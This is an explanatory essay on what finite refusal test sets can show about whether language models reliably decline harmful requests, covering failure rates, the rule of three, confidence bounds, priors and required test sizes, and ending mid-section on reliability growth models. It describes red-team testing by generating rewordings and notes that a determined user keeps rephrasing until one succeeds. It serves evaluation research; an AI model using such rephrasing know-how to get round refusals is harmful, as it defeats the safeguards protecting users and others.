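# What finite test sets can show about whether AI models reliably refuse harmful requests

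## What would it mean to certify that a model refuses?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Some people ask these chatbots for help with hurting others or themselves, so developers train their models to decline such requests. Before releasing a model, they check how well the training worked, usually with a refusal test, in which they send the model a set of harmful requests and count how often it helps. They publish the results in documents called system cards. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main evidence.

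Every such test contains a finite number of prompts, each with one wording, but users can express the same intent (what a request asks for, however it is worded) in any number of ways. A model that declined every prompt in the test may still comply with a rephrasing that the tester never tried. To certify that a model refuses, a tester has to say what the results imply about the untried prompts. The tester could make several different claims about them, some much harder to support than others.

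### How a refusal test works

The tester picks a prompt and sends it to the model, which generates an answer. A judge, which may be a person or another program, uses a scoring rule to decide whether the answer is a failure, meaning a harmful answer where the model should have refused. The tester repeats this for every prompt and reports the share of failures, or more often the share of successes.

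Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a typical example. The company tested the model on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website.

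The judge is often a language model too. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes using "LLM-based grading models" to check each answer against company policy. Other judges give a score, and the tester chooses a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

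These choices affect the result. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-message test conservatively, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient rule would have passed some of them, giving the same model a higher score.

### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a refusal test in two ways. First, a different selection of prompts would have contained different wordings, some easier for the model and some harder. Second, the model's answer to the same prompt can vary. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely pieces. The model may therefore refuse a prompt once and comply when the same prompt is sent again.

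*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, sending each prompt twenty times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once between refusal, partial help and compliance. Some of that variation comes from mixing temperatures, but labels still changed for 12 to 24% of prompts at a fixed temperature of 1.0. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, they changed for 5 to 12%. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

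Larger commercial models vary too. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reran prompts that had apparently made Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 comply, and about four in five of the new answers were again labelled "comply". Human reviewers rejected most of the original "comply" labels, so the figure is better evidence of how consistent the labels are than of how often these models do harm.

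Rare harmful answers are easy to miss. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, worded without tricks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Mistakes by the judge that labeled the answers could account for part of this. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that this judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Either way, a model often has some probability of refusing a prompt, rather than always or never refusing it.

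It also matters whether the tester counts prompts or answers. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The company reported four bad cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were bad. The four prompts could have produced between four and twenty bad answers, so the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The exact rate per answer would have been more useful, because answers are what users receive.

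### How many wordings there are

A tester who tried every wording would avoid the first kind of chance, but even a short request can have millions of wordings. One harmless example is "Could you kindly suggest a simple dinner that a busy parent can quickly make for hungry children?" Leaving aside small words such as "you" and "that", it has ten words. If each of the ten positions has five interchangeable options, such as "suggest", "recommend", "propose", "name" and "describe", the request has 5¹⁰ versions, or 9,765,625.

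Trying all of these roughly 9.8 million one-sentence prompts at one per second would take 113 days. A test of a million prompts, far larger than the public benchmarks, would cover about a tenth of them. Adding a second sentence of the same kind raises the count to roughly 95 trillion, which would take three years to try at a million prompts per second. These counts exclude prompts that change the grammar, switch to another language, or put a conversation before the request.

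Rewordings are easy to produce. Moshood and colleagues wrote a program that edits prompts in ways such as swapping words, inserting or deleting modifiers, and paraphrasing. Starting from 97 requests, five 20-minute runs yielded more than 11,000 distinct rewordings that passed automatic checks on grammar and meaning. Sending rewordings to a commercial model and judging the responses takes more resources, and the researchers cut the set to 1,836 before doing so.

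So the tester has to sample, which is a legitimate method that pollsters use all the time. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, a 2025 survey paper, treats model evaluation as inference from questions that the tester draws independently from a common source. Like a pollster, someone testing refusals has to say which population the sample came from.

### From single prompts to a failure rate

Let *x* be a prompt, including any system prompt and earlier conversation that the model receives with it. The per-prompt failure probability, *q*(*x*), is the chance that one sampled answer to *x* is a failure under the stated scoring rule. Angell and colleagues call this "query-risk".

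The prompt distribution, *D*, is the rule that says how likely each prompt is to come up, either in a test or in real use. The failure rate, *p*, is the average of *q*(*x*) over that distribution:

*p* = E[*q*(*x*)] = the sum, over all prompts *x*, of *D*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)

Here E means "expected value", an average that gives each prompt a weight equal to its probability.

Suppose a harmful request has a million equally likely phrasings, and a model always refuses 999,999 of them and always fails to refuse the other one. Then *q*(*x*) is 1 for that phrasing and 0 for the rest, so the model's failure rate *p* is exactly one in a million.

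That rate depends on both the model and the distribution. If the bad phrasing made up 1% of requests, *p* would be 1%, ten thousand times higher, for the same model. Real test sets can differ greatly from ordinary use by design. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so the published figure is a failure rate over a deliberately hard *D*. OpenAI warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

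The notation also separates the two sources of chance. Suppose the tester draws *n* prompts independently from *D* and samples *k* answers to each. The variance of the measured failure rate, a standard measure of how much it would scatter between repeated tests, is

( Var[*q*(*x*)] + E[*q*(*x*)(1 − *q*(*x*))] / *k* ) / *n*

The term Var[*q*(*x*)] comes from the draw of prompts, and the other term comes from the sampling of answers. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people and AI systems answer questions together, splits the error in its accuracy scores into the same two parts. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the sampling term, while testing more prompts shrinks both. For the invented model the sampling term is zero, because the model either always fails or never fails on a given phrasing, so a tester who repeated one phrasing a thousand times would learn nothing about the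 other 999,999.

With one answer per prompt (*k* = 1), the two terms always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the failure count can't show how the failures are spread. If the invented model had instead failed one time in a million on every phrasing, its test results would have the same distribution.

### Three claims that people confuse

When somebody announces that a model "reliably refuses", they could mean any of these:

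- The failure rate is below a limit: *p* < *L*, for some stated number *L* and some stated distribution *D*. This is an average-case claim.
- The next *N* prompts will produce no failure. This is a forecast.
- No phrasing produces a failure: *q*(*x*) = 0 for every prompt *x* in a stated set. This is a worst-case claim.

The average-case claim holds for the invented model when the limit is above one failure per million prompts, so it is true with a limit of one per 100,000 but not with one per ten million.

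The forecast can't yet be called true or false, because it concerns events that have not happened. If users draw phrasings independently and with equal probability, the chance that *N* prompts pass without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. When *p* is one in a million, that chance is 99.9% for a thousand prompts, about 37% for a million, and less than one in 20,000 for ten million. A failure rate that sounds negligible therefore matters at the scale on which people use these systems. Angell and colleagues use the same figures, a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. There would be two or three on some days and none on about 37% of days.

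The single bad phrasing makes the worst-case claim false, but a random test would be unlikely to reveal this. If the tester drew 10,000 phrasings, there would be a 99% chance of missing the bad one, and the model would then get a perfect score.

How much this matters depends on who is writing the prompts. If users aren't trying to defeat the safeguards, one failure in a million prompts may be tolerable for many kinds of harm. But someone who wants the harmful answer will keep trying phrasings until one works, and can then reuse it or post it online. For anyone who has that phrasing, this model's failure rate is 100%. Testing other phrasings can't rule out such a case unless the tester also knows something about how the model behaves on untested prompts.

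### A certificate and a score

A certificate here consists of an explicit claim, a confidence level and the assumptions behind them. For the invented model, one might read: "With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below one in 10,000 over this list of a million phrasings, under this scoring rule, assuming that we drew the test prompts independently and with equal probability." A reader can check each part and see what would make it wrong. The 95% is how often the method would give an upper limit at or above the true failure rate if the test were repeated many times.

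A benchmark score is the share of a particular list of prompts that a model passed. It can be accurate and useful even if no one uses it to make claims about other prompts. Developers mostly use these scores to compare models, and Kaur points out that comparing two models and bounding the failure rate of one are separate tasks with separate standards. A test can be too small to show that a new model is better than an old one but large enough to support an upper limit on the new model's failure rate.

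Kaur also insists that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester obtained the answers, the scoring rule, the kind of misuse and the sampling. The two scores for Claude Fable 5.1 support this. With a different system prompt, the same underlying model's score rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so its failure rate fell more than elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. A certificate that left out the system prompt would therefore be close to meaningless.

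Results with no failures should be interpreted with the same care. Moshood and colleagues checked statements from system cards against their reworded prompts. Where they found no violation, they wrote "no counterexample observed" rather than calling the statement verified. Several of Anthropic's child-safety benchmark scores are 100%, including one for Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests. The table gives a margin of error for every harmless rate below 100% but none for the perfect scores. Perfect scores are also uncertain, and the amount of uncertainty depends on the number of prompts, which the table does not give.

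## What does a test with no failures show?

A test with no failures is evidence against high failure rates, because a model that failed often would probably have failed at least once. The rates it can rule out depend mainly on the number of prompts. The standard calculation assumes that the tester draws prompts independently from *D* and samples one answer to each, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real tests usually don't meet these assumptions, because rephrasings of one request tend to pass or fail together, testers' prompts differ from users' prompts, and judges make mistakes.

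### The rule of three

A model with failure rate *p* passes all of *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a test of 100 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate would get a clean result 37% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against a rate of 1%. A model with a 5% rate would get one only 0.6% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound lies between these two, at the rate where the chance of a clean test is exactly 5%:

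(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 prompts this gives 2.95%. There is also a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. At 100 prompts it overstates the exact bound by less than 2%, and the gap shrinks as the test grows. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence; for 99% it would be 4.6.

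The rule became known through medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" One of their examples, also discussed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The established agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. That is about twelve times the old agent's risk, so the report did not prove that the new agent was safer.

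*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to the same problem in surgery. It looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

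The exact formula is easy to get wrong. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne proposed a more accurate shortcut, 3/(*n* + 1.7), but mistakenly gave the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*) instead of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A model that failed at the rate given by the mistaken formula would have a 95% chance of passing the test with no failures, so a clean test is almost no evidence against that rate. For 1,000 prompts, the mistaken formula gives 0.005% instead of 0.3%, which is about 58 times too low.

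### When some prompts fail

The usual margin of error for a percentage is uninformative when a test has no failures. Its formula multiplies the observed failure rate by the observed success rate, so the margin comes out as zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted that clinical studies without adverse events commonly reported no confidence interval for this reason. The perfect scores in Anthropic's child-safety table also lack confidence intervals.

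C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a method in 1934 that works for any number of failures. After *k* failures in *n* prompts, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%. With *k* = 0 this is the equation above. With *k* = 1 the tester has to solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure. Statistical software gets the answer from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1: the bound is the 95th percentile of the curve with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound the share of attacks that a safety filter misses.

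For large tests, the bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. The first failure raises it by 58%. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook contrasts this modest rise with the jump in the observed rate from zero to 1/*n*. As far as the average rate goes, 0 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 are similar results, though a developer may feel that one failure has spoiled a perfect record.

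| Prompts tested | Bound after no failures | The same as a fraction | Failures per million requests at that rate | Bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 | 29,513 | 4.7% |
| 313 | 0.953% | 1 in 105 | 9,525 | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 1 in 174 | 5,744 | 0.91% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 1 in 334 | 2,991 | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 1 in 3,339 | 300 | 0.047% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000300% | 1 in 333,809 | 3 | 0.00047% |

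The sizes 313 and 520 are those of StrongREJECT and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful requests.

The tester has to choose *n* before starting. A test of 299 prompts with no failures excludes a failure rate of 1%, and so does a test of 473 prompts with at most one failure. But suppose a tester plans for 299, sees one failure, and then adds 174 more prompts to try to meet the second rule. A model with a 1% failure rate then has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

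### What the 95% means

The 95% means that, over many repeated tests, the bound falls below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The share can be less than 5% because the number of failures is always a whole number. If a model's true failure rate is 0.4%, a test of 1,000 prompts gives too low a bound only when there are no failures, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the true rate is 0.2%, the bound is never too low, because the lowest possible bound, from a test with no failures, is 0.299%.

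The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound across many tests, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below its bound. The two can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models on 299 prompts each. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 fail on 1% of prompts. All ten good models pass without a failure, and so do about 49 of the others, by luck. Each of these 59 models gets an upper bound of 0.997%, but for 83% of them the true rate is above it. The method still works as intended, because only about 5% of all 1,000 tests gave a false bound. Most of the clean results have false bounds because so few of the models were good to begin with.

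Short statements of the rule tend to leave this out. A *British Medical Journal* column, *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, explains that if a study of 100 people shows no event, there is "up to a 3% chance" of seeing it in practice. The true chance may be higher than 3%, though the wording suggests a maximum. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (2013), say more carefully that a risk as high as 3% would have a 5% chance of producing so few events.

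A report with many bounds is also more likely to contain a false one. If a developer tested 16 policy areas separately and gave each its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound was too low could be as high as 56%.

### From the test to a million requests

An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate allows about 3,000 failures in a million requests like the ones in the test. The true number could also be zero, and a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures can't distinguish between these two cases.

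The million here counts only harmful requests drawn from *D*, not all messages. Suppose a service receives 100 million messages a day and one in 1,000 is a request the model should refuse. The service then receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, and the clean test is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a day.

The chance of at least one failure in *N* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

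If a test of *n* prompts produces no failures and the true failure rate equals the 95% upper confidence bound, the chance of at least one failure in the next *N* requests is 1 − 0.05^(*N*/*n*). After a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures, that chance could be as high as 26% over the next 100 requests and 95% over the next 1,000.

We can also work backwards to calculate how large a test would have to be to support a promise about future use. To keep the chance of any failure in *N* requests down to 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 0.051/*N*. A test with no failures can set the bound that low only if it has about 58 times as many prompts as there will be requests. To make this promise for a million harmful requests, a developer would need about 58 million test prompts and no failures.

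### Starting from a prior

Many people want to know the probability that the failure rate is below some limit, which the confidence bound doesn't give. An analyst can calculate it with Bayesian statistics, but has to start with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test.

The usual prior for this kind of problem is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *r* failures in *n* prompts, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). The prior therefore works like an earlier test of *a* + *b* prompts with *a* failures.

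The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After a test of *n* prompts with no failures, it becomes Beta(1, *n* + 1), whose 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), almost the same as the confidence bound. For someone who starts from this prior, a clean test of 1,000 prompts does mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

The posterior also gives the chance that the next *N* prompts will all pass, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1) under the uniform prior. A second test as large as the first has about a 50% chance of being clean, and after 1,000 clean prompts, the chance that a million more will all pass is 0.1%. The 3 in the rule of three is a 95% limit on the average number of failures over many further tests of the same size, but some users commonly mistake it for a limit on the number in a single test. That number also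 varies by chance, so Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, use forecasts of this kind to correct the mistake and suggest a "Rule of Four" for a single test. Under the uniform prior, a second test of the same size has about a 6% chance of more than three failures and about a 3% chance of more than four.

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use. The choice hardly matters when a test has plenty of failures, because the data outweigh the prior, but it matters a lot when there are none. Winkler and colleagues compared priors commonly called noninformative, which are supposed to add no information of their own. For the contrast agent, with no reactions in 167 patients, the uniform prior puts the 95th percentile of the reaction rate at 1.8%. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, puts it at 1.1%, and priors closer to Beta(0, 0) can put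 it arbitrarily close to zero. Before any data are collected, all of these priors also give a 50% chance that more than half of patients would have a serious reaction, which no radiologist would believe.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use their prior knowledge. For the new agent, they set the prior average risk at 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and gave a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits both judgments is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 cases with no failures, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95th percentile to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% upper bound from the rule of three.

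Much of that reduction comes from the prior's shape. The curve that fits the two judgments puts about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, even though the judgments themselves sound modest. A radiologist who expected the new agent to resemble the old one would probably not accept that. Winkler and colleagues tried much weaker and stronger priors, and the 95th percentile never rose above 0.4%, but they kept the prior's average at 0.15% throughout.

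They also argue that choosing a cautious estimate can make a decision less safe. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Either she was ill or this was the program's first false alarm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the false-alarm rate. Using that figure, with a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that she was ill is below 2%. Using the average false-alarm rate from a posterior based on expert advice, the chance was 5.3%. The supposedly cautious figure made illness look less likely. An upper bound on a failure rate is cautious only when the decision gets safer as the assumed rate goes up.

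Tuyl and colleagues accept that a default prior can be useful and defend the uniform prior as the best of the common ones, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. Eddings, in the second of the 2002 letters, would report data without a prior. He proposed listing every failure rate that explains the result reasonably well compared with the best explanation. For a test with no failures, the best explanation is a failure rate of zero, and the exact 95% bound is the rate at which that result is one-twentieth as probable as it would be at zero. Winkler and colleagues replied that somebody usually has to make a decision, so researchers should commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under reasonable alternatives.

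That advice suits refusal tests, where the prior is especially open to dispute. A developer might base the prior on the previous model's record, but the new model was trained differently, and a developer who wants to release it has an incentive to choose a favorable prior. Publishing the confidence bound next to the posterior would let readers see how much of the reassurance came from the test rather than the prior.

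*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own beta distribution for the chance that the model refuses it, and updates that distribution after every sampled answer. Evaluators can then choose which prompt to sample next based on the results so far, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Choosing prompts this way brought little benefit on 100 harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. The method measures uncertainty about these 100 prompts and doesn't extend to other wordings.

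No beta prior can support the claim that a model never fails, because it gives zero probability to any exact failure rate, including zero. Harold Jeffreys avoided this problem by assigning some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) analyzes a version that assigns a quarter of the probability to "always succeeds", a quarter to "always fails" and spreads the other half evenly over the rates in between. With this prior, the probability that the model never fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3) after *n* trials without a failure, or 99.8% after 1,000 prompts.

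This apparently strong support for a worst-case claim depends on which failure rates are considered as alternatives to perfection. The half of the prior probability that was spread evenly falls almost entirely on failure rates above 1%, which 1,000 prompts without a failure easily rule out. If the only alternative were a failure rate of one in a million, with a prior probability of 75%, the same test result would leave the probability of perfection almost unchanged at 25%.

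### How much one result should change a belief

Kaur avoids choosing a full prior by comparing two specific failure rates. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur usually sets a failure rate *p* against half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean test the ratio in favor of the lower rate is

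[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ

A model with a 0.5% failure rate is 13.7 times as likely to get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure as a model with a 1% rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should, after a clean result, put the chance of the lower one at 93%. For rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is only 1.30, which raises a 50% chance to 56%. For one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, it is 1.03, so a clean result gives almost no help in distinguishing them.

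A single failure among the 520 prompts would favor the higher rate, but only if failures are rare enough. The higher rate makes a failure on any given prompt twice as probable, but it also makes the other 519 passes less probable. Let *n* be the number of prompts and *p* the higher rate. For small rates, a test with no failures favors the lower rate by a factor of about e^(*np*/2), and one failure favors the higher rate by about 2/e^(*np*/2). These factors are equal when *np* = ln 2, or 0.693. For 520 prompts, that is a failure rate of 1.33 in 1,000, and either result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.41. Below this rate, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. In Kaur's example the rate is one in 1,000, so one failure shifts the odds by a factor of 1.54 and no failures by 1.30.

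Above the crossing rate, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one, which Kaur offers as a reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. But above twice the crossing rate, or 2.67 in 1,000, one failure also favors the lower rate. A test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure favors 0.5% by a factor of 6.8. A test with no failures is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

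All of this concerns average rates. One reproducible failure refutes the worst-case claim at any test size, provided the judge classified it correctly. Kaur treats the worst-case claim as a separate question and warns against mixing the two comparisons, because that makes a single failure look about eighteen times as informative as a test with no failures.

### Are existing test sets large enough?

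Kaur also calculated how often a model with a known failure rate would pass public test sets without a failure. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance (0.999³¹³) of a clean result on StrongREJECT and a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) on AdvBench. Kaur calls these "false-certification" probabilities. They are the share of models with this failure rate that would pass, which is different from the share of passing models that are bad. A clean result leads to an error only if someone takes it as proof of a rate below one in 1,000. A tester who reports the correct upper bound for 313 prompts, 0.953%, is still right about this model, because its failure rate of 0.1% is below that bound.

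Kaur's sample sizes for four failure rates show when a small test is enough. The last three rows again compare each rate with half that rate.

| What a clean test should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
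| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts. The factor required for a decision depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts from even odds, it should ask for a factor of 100.

Kaur looked at eight public suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a 1% failure rate when a test has no failures, but none has the 2,995 needed to exclude a rate of one in 1,000. The comparison covers only size, because the suites don't all measure the same thing. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test.

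For the rarest harms, Kaur assumes that cost limits a test to 100,000 independent prompts. A test of that size with no failures can shift the odds between two failure rates by a factor of two only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers for their study, but to only 313 different requests, so generating answers cheaply doesn't remove the need for many different prompts.

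A test with enough prompts to exclude a 1% failure rate may also not exclude it, even when the model's true rate is lower. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a clean result, it would need a rate of about 0.07%. So 299 prompts are likely to be enough only for a model whose failure rate is far below 1%.

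### Why comparing two models takes more prompts

A developer often wants to show that a new model fails half as often as the old one. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model, using a statistical test with a 5% chance of finding an improvement when there is none. That is about twelve times the 299 prompts that, with no failures, can exclude a 1% failure rate for one model.

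Comparing two models takes more prompts than showing that one model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, because both models' results vary by chance, while the limit has no sampling error. With 299 prompts each, the old model should fail about three times and the new one once or twice. The expected difference is 1.5 failures, but chance typically moves it by about two in either direction, so the better model could easily do worse. With 3,679 prompts each, the expected counts are about 37 and 18. The expected difference is then about 18 failures, and chance typically moves it by only about seven. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

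Among the suites Kaur examined, the chance of detecting this halving ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. For AdvBench it is 22.6%, so a test using its 520 prompts would usually miss a real improvement of this size.

Comparing the two models' upper bounds doesn't solve the problem, because each bound depends on how many prompts the model received. Quigley and colleagues give a hospital example in which staff inserted 500 feeding tubes with two serious complications, a rate of 0.4%. After a change of procedure, they inserted 125 with none. The rule of three gives the new procedure an upper bound of 2.4%, which looks worse than the old rate only because the procedure is new. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when *n* attempts produce no complications. Here that gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. This is very weak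 evidence, since a procedure with an unchanged risk of 0.4% would have no complications in 125 insertions 61% of the time.

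## Why can testing alone not show ultra-high reliability?

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure, so some reliability requirements are too strict for any practical test to confirm. Engineers call reliability at this level ultra-high. They encountered the problem decades ago in the software that flies aircraft and shuts down nuclear reactors. Writers still cite two papers on it from 1993. Butler and Finelli analyzed flight control at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini covered critical software in general, and looked at evidence other than tests, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

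### How long would a flight computer have to run?

Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less often than once in ten million hours. Their main example has a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain why airliners have a similar limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that only just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

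The direct way to check the requirement is to run the system under real operating conditions and wait for it to fail. If the system only just meets the requirement, the first failure takes 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Running more copies shortens the wait in proportion, to 114,000 years for ten copies and 114 years for 10,000. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten. One failure is also a poor basis for estimating the failure rate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures must run three times as long to give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, which is 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

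### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini ask how likely a program is to run for another *t* hours if it has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures come at a constant average rate of λ per hour, so the program survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). Nobody knows λ, so they start with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives λ the posterior density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), which favors low rates. The chance of surviving *t* more hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over that posterior, with the integral running from zero to infinity:

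∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. It would need to run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of lasting another billion.

A more favorable prior gives a more optimistic forecast, but most of the improvement comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after it had run for 1,000 hours without failure. One such prior already gives a 45.8% chance before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so anyone who accepts the result must have nearly believed it beforehand.

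The same calculation works for prompts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines reliability as the chance of getting through a stated number of future tasks without a failure. With a uniform prior, that chance is again (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1) for the next *N* prompts after *n* clean ones. After 10,000 clean prompts, the chance that the next million are also clean is about 1%. Raising it to 95% would take about 19 million clean prompts. The confidence bound required 58 million for a similar guarantee because it uses the highest plausible failure rate, while this forecast averages over all possible rates.

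### Extrapolating from bug fixes

Developers usually test a program, fix the bug behind each failure and test again. A reliability growth model is a curve fitted to the improvement from one fix to the next. Analysts extend the curve to predict the reliability of the latest version. If the curve were right, the failures of earlier versions would also be evidence about the latest one, which would then need less testing.

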